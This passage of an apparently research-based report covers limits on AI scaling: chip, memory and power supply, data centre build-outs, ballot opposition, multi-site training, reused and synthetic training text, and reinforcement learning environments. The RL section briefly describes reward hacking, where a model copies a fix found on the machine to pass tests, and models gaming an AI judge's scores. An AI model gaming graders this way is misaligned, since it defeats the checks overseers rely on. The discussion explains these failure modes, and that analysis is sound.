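| High-bandwidth memory | More than a year in 2024 | Analysts forecast growth of 45% a year to 2028 |
| Chips and racks | About half a year | Growing fast, but labs paid a premium for quick delivery in 2026 |
| Buildings | 1 to 3.6 years | The largest sites reached about 1 gigawatt in 2026 |
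| Grid connection | Up to 2 years for a transformer, about 10 for a transmission line | The main delay for many new sites |
| On-site gas power | Under 2 years, if turbines are available | Turbines are scarce |

Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC can't expand quickly, because the machines it needs take 12 to 18 months to arrive and months more to reach full output. But it can give AI chips a bigger share of its existing factories. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's projected 2024 output of 2 million H100s would take up only about 5% of one generation of TSMC's production lines.

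Chip output has grown since 2024, when TSMC made between 1 million and 2 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped Google's own AI chips with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, twice as much as in the second quarter.

The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor and its memory into one working unit. TSMC expected to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024, to about 34,000 wafers a month. Two more years of growth at the planned 60% would bring it to

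34,000 × 1.6² ≈ 87,000 wafers a month

by the end of 2026. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, is a separate shortage. By 2024 its makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. They increased production that year largely by converting lines that had made ordinary memory, which other computers also need.

Once a building has a roof, the builders still have to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Epoch AI allows 150 days for this when it estimates opening dates from satellite images. Going from breaking ground to operation takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years at the largest sites, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

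Each site also needs far more electricity than its chips use. An H100 draws 700 watts, but its share of the servers, networking, cooling and power distribution brings the total to about 1,700. Getting this much power from the grid can take years. According to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*, waits for large transformers have gone from months to years, and gas turbines are even harder to get. New American power plants have recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

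Many AI companies have avoided the wait by generating power on site, usually from natural gas, as Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, explains. The cost of delay makes this worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion of computing hardware. New chips offer about 30% more computing for the money each year, so a year of waiting costs the owner of that hardware roughly

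$30 billion × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3) ≈ $7 billion

in lost value. A gas plant without carbon capture cost about $900 million per gigawatt in the 2024 study. Even at several times that price, building a private power plant would be cheaper than leaving the chips idle for a year.

### Why bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's stock of compute adds about a year to the lead time. A small lab can rent chips within days, but a very large one has to wait for factories and power plants.

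| What the lab needs | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

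Going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold steps and adds four to five years.

The longer waits slow investment because nobody knows how well a much larger stock of compute would pay. Investors put in some money, wait for the new models to earn revenue, and then decide whether to put in more. If each round takes longer, so does every decision that depends on its results. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and its stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. That trend leads to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it around 2035, which implies average growth of

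(1,000 ÷ 15)^(1/10) ≈ 1.5-fold a year.

Growth in training compute would slow later than growth in the total stock of chips. Epoch AI thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips. OpenAI had room to do this because final training runs used so little of its research compute. That would leave it less compute for experiments, which Epoch AI expected would make new methods harder to find.

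Epoch AI is itself uncertain about the size of the effect. Later in its account, it uses eight months per tenfold step and says that four is plausible. Companies can also shorten the wait by building as fast as xAI did with Colossus, or by applying for permits before raising the money.

The leading labs' spending had not slowed by late 2026. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling, both faster than the 2.2-fold trend Epoch had expected to weaken. But the labs rented much of this capacity from companies that had already built it, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, and the supply of existing capacity to rent is running out.

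### How large a training run could be by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated how large a training run each of four limits would allow, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, an increase similar to that from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
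| Power across several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed, it started with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to save another factor of two, and runs to last three times as long:

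27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts.

The United States had roughly 40 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2024. At 15% growth a year, it would have about 90 gigawatts by 2030, leaving 30 gigawatts for AI after other uses. Epoch AI guessed that the company with the largest share could put about a quarter of this AI capacity, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

The latency limit comes from delays that more chips can't remove. A model has to finish one batch of training text before it can start the next. Within a batch, the data passes through the model's layers in order, then back again. Each layer requires eight large multiplications across the two passes. Each multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, mostly because the chips have to exchange results, so each layer takes about 110 microseconds per batch.

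A hypothetical model with 1,000 layers would therefore need at least 0.11 seconds per batch, and could process about 210 million batches in nine months. At 60 million tokens per batch, the size rumoured for GPT-4, that comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, the largest run would be

0.3 × (1.3 × 10¹⁶)² ≈ 5 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Very large runs also have to spread each multiplication over many servers, which raises the latency to about 400 microseconds per layer. The model can then process little more than a quarter as much text, and the largest possible run is about 13 times smaller. A lab could use larger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns very little from the extra text. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about 6,000 times larger than Grok 4's training run, so latency is not a problem for any lab today.

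The forecast looks reachable given recent growth. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by 2030 takes a 400-fold increase, or about 3.3-fold a year, which is slower than the fivefold growth a year since 2020.

A year later, Epoch AI returned to the question of power with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), they forecast how much power the largest training runs will draw. The calculation divides the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. With values near the middle of their ranges,

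4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8-fold growth in power a year.

Their full range is 2.2 to 2.9, which Epoch AI converts to 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030. Most of the uncertainty on the high side comes from how long labs will let a run last. A lab that wants results within a few months needs more chips running at once, and so more power. The forecast estimates demand, and Epoch AI warns that suppliers may not be able to provide that much electricity, especially at the high end.

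### Electricity or chips

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on expanding American computing capacity. It emphasizes "speed-to-power", or how quickly a site can get electricity, which fits Nadella's complaint.

Ostrovsky thinks the United States will "probably" produce enough electricity. American power generation hasn't grown for decades, but neither has demand. Power is also cheap compared with chips, so a company that can afford the hardware can usually afford a power plant too.

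Electricity generation can grow quickly where developers expect to make money, as it has in Texas. Peak solar output on the state's main grid rose from 4 gigawatts in December 2020 to 29.8 in September 2025, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. Solar power stops at night, so a data centre also needs batteries or another source. But the United States has also added reliable power quickly, building about 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010.

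The existing grid also has spare capacity for most of the year, because utilities build it for the few hours when demand is highest. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that it could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. That is most of the 100 gigawatts that American AI data centres might need by 2030. This would be hard in practice, because labs don't want to interrupt training runs when demand peaks, such as on the hottest afternoon of the year.

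Epoch AI judged in 2024 that power supply was easier to expand than chip supply, because many companies can build power plants but very few can make advanced chips or the memory they use. TSMC's customers were still asking for more chips in 2026, which suggests that electricity wasn't the only serious shortage, since companies would stop ordering chips they couldn't power.

China has plenty of electricity but limited access to advanced chips. Epoch AI (2025) calculates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of average American electricity demand but only 2.5% of China's. Yet Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Alibaba's larger site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. This gap shows that a large electricity supply is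 not much help without good chips. Because export controls explain much of the gap, it doesn't show what an American company would do with more power.

The rise in chip rental prices during 2026 doesn't show whether chips, electricity or buildings are scarce, because the rental price covers all three and would rise if any of them were short. Grid connections and buildings probably often determine when a particular site opens, while chip and memory factories probably limit how much computing power the world can add by 2030.

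### Records and delays at the largest sites

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Its power capacity has grown about 2.3-fold a year. More efficient chips account for the difference. Computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 2.3), which matches the 40% annual improvement in the energy efficiency of leading AI chips. The estimate for computing capacity rests on only ten record-setting observations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

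The largest site by power in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the site's computing hardware at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with 946 for Colossus 2 and 824 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips.

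Growth in the size of the largest AI data centers is likely to pause. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected several big sites to open after that, including Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The trend since 2024 would give more than 5 million by that date, so Hyperion would be only about four months behind the trend if it opens on time. Epoch AI thinks delays are more likely than early openings.

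Builders have a mixed record of meeting schedules. In 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to open in March 2026, and the whole site to be running by September 2027. The first phase was operating by mid-April, but Epoch AI now expects the whole site to be completed in the second quarter of 2028. Plans for the site may have changed, so construction delays may not account for all of the difference.

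Abilene has done better. Its developer aimed to reach 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, two years after starting work. By November of that year the site had roughly 1.15 gigawatts, if cooling and other equipment add the 40% that Epoch AI usually assumes. The projected date for Hyperion to pass 1.5 gigawatts has moved earlier, from late 2029 or 2030 in the 2025 study of lead times to 2028 in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking.

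Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that Stargate as a whole, OpenAI's $500 billion building programme, had 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026 and is projected to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, a thirtyfold increase. Most of the sites had no chips running when Epoch AI counted them.

The forecast of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run by 2030 assumed nearly 20 million H100-equivalents, more than five times Hyperion's planned capacity. If single sites keep growing 3.3-fold a year, one could reach that size in mid-2029. At 2.3-fold a year, the low end of the plausible range, it would take until early 2030. That would leave little time for the training run, which could last most of a year.

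### Local opposition

American voters have become a serious obstacle to new data centres. On 3 November 2026 the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres using more than 25 megawatts, and five other Ohio communities banned them outright (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

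Voters worried about noise, land, water and pressure on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also describes anger over utility bills and pollution. The evidence on bills is mixed. A 2025 study cited by Ostrovsky found that electricity prices often rose less than the national average in states with many data centres. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

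The pollution is partly a result of building quickly. xAI powered Colossus 1 with gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis. On-site gas gets a data centre running sooner, but the pollution is a good reason for other towns to refuse one.

The ballot results probably won't affect model training much before 2028, because the largest sites due by then are already under construction. Some measures were only advisory, and a developer turned away by one town can often go to another. State governments could disrupt the industry's plans far more. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator-elect James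 Talarico wants to end a state tax break for data centres worth a projected $3.3 billion. A halt in Texas would matter more than bans in dozens of small towns, since OpenAI and Microsoft are both expanding in Abilene alone.

### Splitting a run across several sites

A lab that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run between several sites. Each site processes part of every batch, and the sites then exchange their results and update the model together. The sites can be far apart. Epoch AI considered an 11,000-kilometre fibre-optic loop connecting data centres across the United States, on which data would take about 0.11 seconds to travel in each exchange. A 300-day run would have time for about 240 million updates, enough for far more training than anyone plans for 2030.

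The amount of data to exchange is a bigger difficulty. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about five seconds through a single high-end network switch, which would limit a 300-day run to around 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Labs can install more switches and fibre, and Epoch AI expected this to raise the limit to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by 2030. The extra equipment would be cheap compared with the chips.

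Google has trained Gemini models across more than one data centre, although by mid-2026 nobody was known to have done this at the largest scale. Microsoft is building data centres for training at that scale. Its Fairwater sites will have more than 2 gigawatts of power across connected buildings, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*.

Labs will probably need to split their largest training runs across several sites by the end of the decade. The biggest power plant in the United States can generate about 7 gigawatts, less than half of the high-end forecast for a single run in 2030. The low-end forecast is 4 gigawatts, which is still more than any site in Epoch AI's ranking is due to have in 2028. Using several sites lets a lab draw on different regional grids and avoid places where voters have banned construction. The run still needs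 the same number of chips, and slightly more electricity in total.

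## Can repeated, synthetic and task-generated data replace new human text?

A shortage of human writing will slow AI progress only if developers have nothing else to train on, and they already reuse the same text several times, have models write new text, and build practice tasks that a program can score. Repetition and model-written text can probably increase the effective supply of text several times over, although most of the careful experiments used very small models. Practice tasks have worked very well in mathematics and programming, but less well in other fields.

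### Training on the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated passes over the same text improve a model. The first few passes helped nearly as much as new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained four times on 44 billion tokens had only 0.5% more error on unseen text than one that trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

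Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes after the first,

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))].

Four passes (R = 3) are equivalent to having about 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes to about 10.5 times as much. However many passes are made, the multiple can't exceed 16. A lab with 100 trillion distinct tokens would get the equivalent of 370 trillion from four passes, so the threefold allowance for repetition in the usual estimate of the text stock looks reasonable. Adding computer code could also help, doubling the effective supply of text even on tests that involved no programming.

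The formula has a known flaw, which is that extra passes never do any harm in it. In practice a model eventually starts to memorise its training text, and its error on other text rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, corrected this by adding a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest version,

penalty = P × R × (parameters ÷ distinct tokens),

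where P is a constant fitted to the experiments. Repetition therefore does more damage when the model is large or the text is scarce. To test the correction, they gave three formulas the same 500 million tokens and the same compute, then trained the model that each one recommended. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Formula | Recommended parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
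|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| The 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| The 2026 formula | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

A lab with plenty of chips but little text should therefore train a larger model rather than make a tenth pass over the same text. This reverses the 2023 advice to use smaller models and more passes.

#### When compute is unlimited

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how much better a model could get if the amount of text were fixed but compute were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, the largest model did worse than a model less than half its size, because it memorised too much of the text.

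Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step, so the model keeps a pattern only if the text keeps reinforcing it. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the standard one. With this setting, the largest model performed as well as the standard method would have with 2.1 times as much text.

The team then trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters together gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. By extrapolation, the team estimated that infinitely many infinitely large models would raise this to 5.17 times. Running several models for every answer would take a lot of compute, but the team kept 83% of the benefit by training one small model on text generated by eight others of its size.

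These gains use an enormous amount of compute. Assuming eight passes over the text, which is probably too few, the five models took

5 × 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A single pass over the 200 million tokens at the Chinchilla ratio would have taken 0.3 × (2 × 10⁸)² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, more than 5,000 times less. With 100 trillion tokens, the more compute-intensive approach would need more than 10³¹ FLOP, about 80 times the largest run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030, so frontier labs can't get the full gain this way.

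Some of the gain takes little extra computation, though. Stronger weight decay adds no training steps, and Lovelace and colleagues found that it cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. Xu and colleagues added a second training task in which the model predicts text after some of the preceding tokens have been hidden at random, so it can't rely on memorised details. Adding this task to strong weight decay helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, but required more computation per step.

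These experiments used far less text than a frontier model does. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trained on 165,000 times as much text as the 200 million tokens that Kim and colleagues started with. They found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is encouraging, but that is still only about 1/20,000 of V4-Pro's training text.

They also tested a setup closer to ordinary practice, giving an existing 3-billion-parameter model extra training on mathematics. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. The comparison favors the method, because changing the batch size alone raised the score on the smaller dataset by almost four points, and the larger run received no similar tuning.

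### Text written by models

Developers make synthetic text in several ways. They can ask a model to rewrite a web page more clearly, or to write questions and answers based on it. They can ask for a new textbook chapter on a given topic. They can also distil a stronger model by training another model on its output. These methods overlap, because a strong model that rewrites a page may add information from its own training.

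Developers already train models on huge amounts of synthetic text. About two thirds of the K2-Horizon pretraining text was synthetic. *Eating the Rainbow*, by the data company DatologyAI, describes preparing 20 trillion tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models, about half of them synthetic. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that the synthetic share was typically below 20% in earlier successes.

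Two sets of controlled experiments on the best share of synthetic data in pretraining got very different answers. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models, mostly at Meta. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, ran similar experiments at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

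| | Meta experiments | Hugging Face experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 100 million to 3 billion parameters | Mostly 1.2 billion |
| Training text | Up to 200 billion tokens | 21 billion tokens |
| Human text in the mix | Unfiltered web pages | Filtered educational pages |
| Measure of success | Error in predicting ordinary text | Scores on 12 benchmarks |
| Best synthetic share | About 30% | 60% to 80% |

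The choice of measure probably explains much of the disagreement. The Hugging Face team used models to turn web pages into mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions. Training on these improved results on tests of factual knowledge and reading comprehension but worsened them on some tests of everyday common sense. Training on text that looks like benchmark questions helps a model more on benchmarks than at predicting ordinary web pages.

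Both teams found that mixing synthetic and human text worked better than using synthetic text alone. At larger data budgets, Kang and colleagues reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster with one third rewritten text than with web pages alone. Some of that speedup may have come from cleaning up messy pages, since their web text was unfiltered. The benefit also seemed to be smaller for larger models, so the method may help less at the frontier.

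Developers can make text they now discard useful for training by rewriting it. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a high-quality training set with rewritten low-quality pages, the average score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. Filters usually remove more than half of all web text, so there is a large supply to rewrite.

Price is a minor obstacle, because a small model can do the rewriting. For most kinds of rewriting, models with more than about 1 billion parameters brought no consistent benefit. The Hugging Face team produced 33 million tokens per chip-hour. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about 300,000 chip-hours, or roughly $600,000 at $2 an hour.

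#### What a rewritten page can add

A rewritten page contains the same facts as the original, so the benefit of more versions should run out. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text plus up to 32 rewritten versions of each page. The benefit levelled off at the equivalent of having 1.48 times as much human text.

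Longer documents did better. The team split each page into pieces and had a model explain how each piece followed from what came before. This raised the gain to 1.80, with less sign of levelling off. However, the explanations came from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the improvement may have come from knowledge Llama had already learned.

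Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this problem by training the text generator on the same limited text as the final model. They searched the text for related pairs of documents, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it. They then trained the generator to write the second document given the first, and used it to produce a large collection of new documents.

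In the largest experiment in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters had 50 billion distinct tokens of human text and enough compute to process a trillion. One version repeated that text 20 times, another also used synthetic documents, and a third had access to up to 20 times as much distinct human text. The paper reports that the synthetic documents closed up to 60% of the gap between the first version and the third.

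This is the best evidence that developers can get more out of a fixed stock of text without help from a stronger model. The remaining 40% is unsurprising, because a generator can connect two documents in a new way but can't supply the result of an experiment that neither mentions.

Distillation, by contrast, moves knowledge from one model (the teacher) to another (the student). It helps labs that are behind much more than leading labs, since a student's improvement tends to fade as it approaches its teacher. A leading lab can still use distillation by training a model too expensive to release and having it write training text for a cheaper one, as labs do according to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. But the lab needs another source for the expensive model's abilities.

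### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic text is that models trained on other models' output will get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. The problem starts with rare things. Suppose one web page in a million describes a certain disease, and a model has learned that proportion exactly. If it writes a million pages, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is

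(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

A new model trained only on those pages would have no information about the disease, and neither would any later model trained on its output. Unusual topics disappear this way while common ones remain, and mistakes can also build up from one model to the next.

The argument that training on model-generated text makes models worse assumes that each generation's text replaces the human text. If developers keep the human text, the next model can still learn about a disease that the generated text leaves out. In 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues had a model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on both that text and the original human text. The new model performed better than the one that had generated the text.

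Checking the output, for instance by running a program a model wrote, also helps. This removes mistakes but doesn't restore topics the model never writes about. To cover those, a developer can start each request from a different human-written document. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes a quick test in which Claude, asked for stories about a historical event, set three out of four at the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Supplying a Wikipedia article avoids this repetition.

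The kind and quantity of synthetic data also matter. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration with rewritten web pages, but saw the pattern that collapse theory predicts when they mixed in textbooks a model had written from scratch. Models eventually beat those trained on web pages alone when textbooks made up one third of the data, but did worse at two thirds.

Synthetic text can also be too uniform, even when each piece is good. Niklaus and colleagues asked several models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000, while SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution only 68% of the time. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. In a larger sample, more than three quarters of Qwen 3's texts began with the same word.

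None of these experiments ran for more than one generation. A total collapse is unlikely because labs can keep their old collections of human text. Models' knowledge of recent events is at greater risk, because it has to come from new web pages, and labs can't always tell which of those pages a model wrote.

### From a coding task to a better model

Reinforcement learning environments train models on practice tasks instead of text. Suppose an online shop's program crashes whenever a customer enters an empty discount code. To turn this bug into a task, a task builder takes the program as it was just before a programmer fixed the bug, along with a test that fails because of the bug.

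The prompt is an instruction to stop the crash. In the environment, the model can read and change files in a copy of the program and run commands. When the model ends its attempt, a grader runs the failing test and the program's other tests, which passed before. The score is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

The model makes many attempts at the same task. If 16 out of 64 succeed, the average score is 0.25, and a simple training method compares each attempt with that average:

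successful attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
failed attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely. If all 64 attempts succeed or all 64 fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The task therefore has to be hard but possible for the model. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, young AI companies and frontier labs for Epoch AI's *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (January 2026). Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts at the start of training. Once it succeeds in about 70%, a lab might replace the task with harder ones.

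The grader also has to be hard to fool. In the example, the model might find a later version of the program on the same computer and copy the fix. It would score 1 and learn to look for answers instead of repairing programs. This is called reward hacking, and the interviewees consistently named resistance to it as the most important mark of quality. One founder said that achieving this takes "many many iterations".

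#### The market for tasks

| Item | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Compute for training on one task | About $2,400 |

The last figure comes from Mechanize, a company that builds environments. By that figure, a lab that saves $1,000 by buying a cheaper but bad task may waste $2,400 of compute on it. Labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to a task as for access shared with rivals.

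The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on them would take about $2.4 billion of compute. Compute would still cost more than the tasks, but the two costs would be much closer than those of compute and text in pretraining.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality than about money. One founder called maintaining quality while growing "the number one bottleneck". Finding experts was fairly easy, but it was harder to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't having a chatbot write the tasks. A lab researcher complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy copies of websites, built quickly with AI.

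Founders who sell tasks have an interest in calling good ones scarce, but the complaint about useless environments came from a customer. It also fits the description of a market short of skilled managers, a shortage that should ease as companies gain experience.

### How little each attempt teaches

Oxford researcher Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning has a deeper problem. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. Each token is one of 50,000 or 100,000 possibilities, so the right answer contains up to about 16 bits of information. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits for a well-trained model, which can already guess most tokens.

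In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens before learning whether it succeeded. A yes-or-no result contains at most 1 bit, which makes 0.0001 bits per token. On harder tasks the model may write a million tokens per attempt, and

3 bits ÷ 0.000001 bits = 3 million.

Overall, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information for the same computation. Very hard tasks provide even less because the result is usually a predictable failure. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, each result contains only 0.14 bits on average.

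Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits and that some bits are more valuable than others. Learning whether a repair worked, for example, is more useful than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Graders can also give partial credit. A fixed disadvantage, however large, makes training more expensive but doesn't make returns shrink. Returns would shrink only if attempts kept getting longer, which they do as labs move to longer tasks.

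In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's published results that increasing reinforcement learning compute 10,000-fold improved performance about as much as letting a trained model use 100 times as much compute to answer. Labs had managed such increases because they started from almost nothing, and Ord expected further ones to become impractical soon. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that this estimate was based on limited data, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

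In the year since October 2025, reinforcement learning has improved models more than Ord's figures suggested. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, attributed the major gains of late 2025 to labs using more compute for it. By autumn 2026, AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures. Labs don't publish how much compute they used, so Ord may still be right about how much the method needs, but it clearly wasn't about to stop producing gains in October 2025.

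### Work that no program can score

Ord thought reinforcement learning succeeded despite its inefficiency because it teaches narrow skills very well. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so a model that improves at one subject usually improves at thousands of others. Ord, like Sutskever, expected the gains from reinforcement learning to stay closer to the tasks that labs had chosen.

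Mathematics and programming were the obvious first choices for training on generated tasks. Programming had a huge public record of code, and tests can check a new program in seconds. In mathematics, Alibaba's Qwen team gathered up to a trillion tokens of exercises, solutions and synthetic problems, according to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*. Computers can check the answers to many mathematical problems, and models can practise on them without simulated workplace software such as Slack. Because both fields had good data and fast, automatic checking, we can't tell from their progress which mattered more.

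Even between these two fields, the gains don't carry over completely. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the best model overall, with a record score of 170 on its mathematics index. On software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These differences are modest. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

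Labs now buy tasks that train models to file expense reports, update customer records and make spreadsheets. These purchases also suggest that practice in mathematics and programming was not enough to teach models office work.

A program can still check the results of many of these office tasks. For work that can't be checked this way, *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) discusses using a second model as a judge, often with a written list of criteria, or comparing a model's work with changes that real programmers made. A judge can assess an essay or a business plan, but the model may learn to get higher scores from the judge without doing better work. Tests don't fully measure the quality of code either. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass but only some are well designed.

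Labs can also skip the scoring and train a model on good examples of finished work. This suits tasks that an expert can easily demonstrate but can't write a reliable grader for. It again requires human data, though much less than pretraining does.

Models still do worse on work graded by hand than on mathematics, as Epoch AI found when it tried recent models on its own staff's tasks. But a test of one organisation's work can't show whether the models lacked practice at that kind of job or lacked something more general.

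### Experiments that would settle it

A large lab could test the substitutes for text by repeating the experiment of Yang and colleagues on a much bigger scale. It would train one model on 30 trillion distinct tokens. It would train a second on only 3 trillion, plus repetitions and synthetic documents from a generator that had used nothing else. With 50 billion active parameters, each final run would take

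6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

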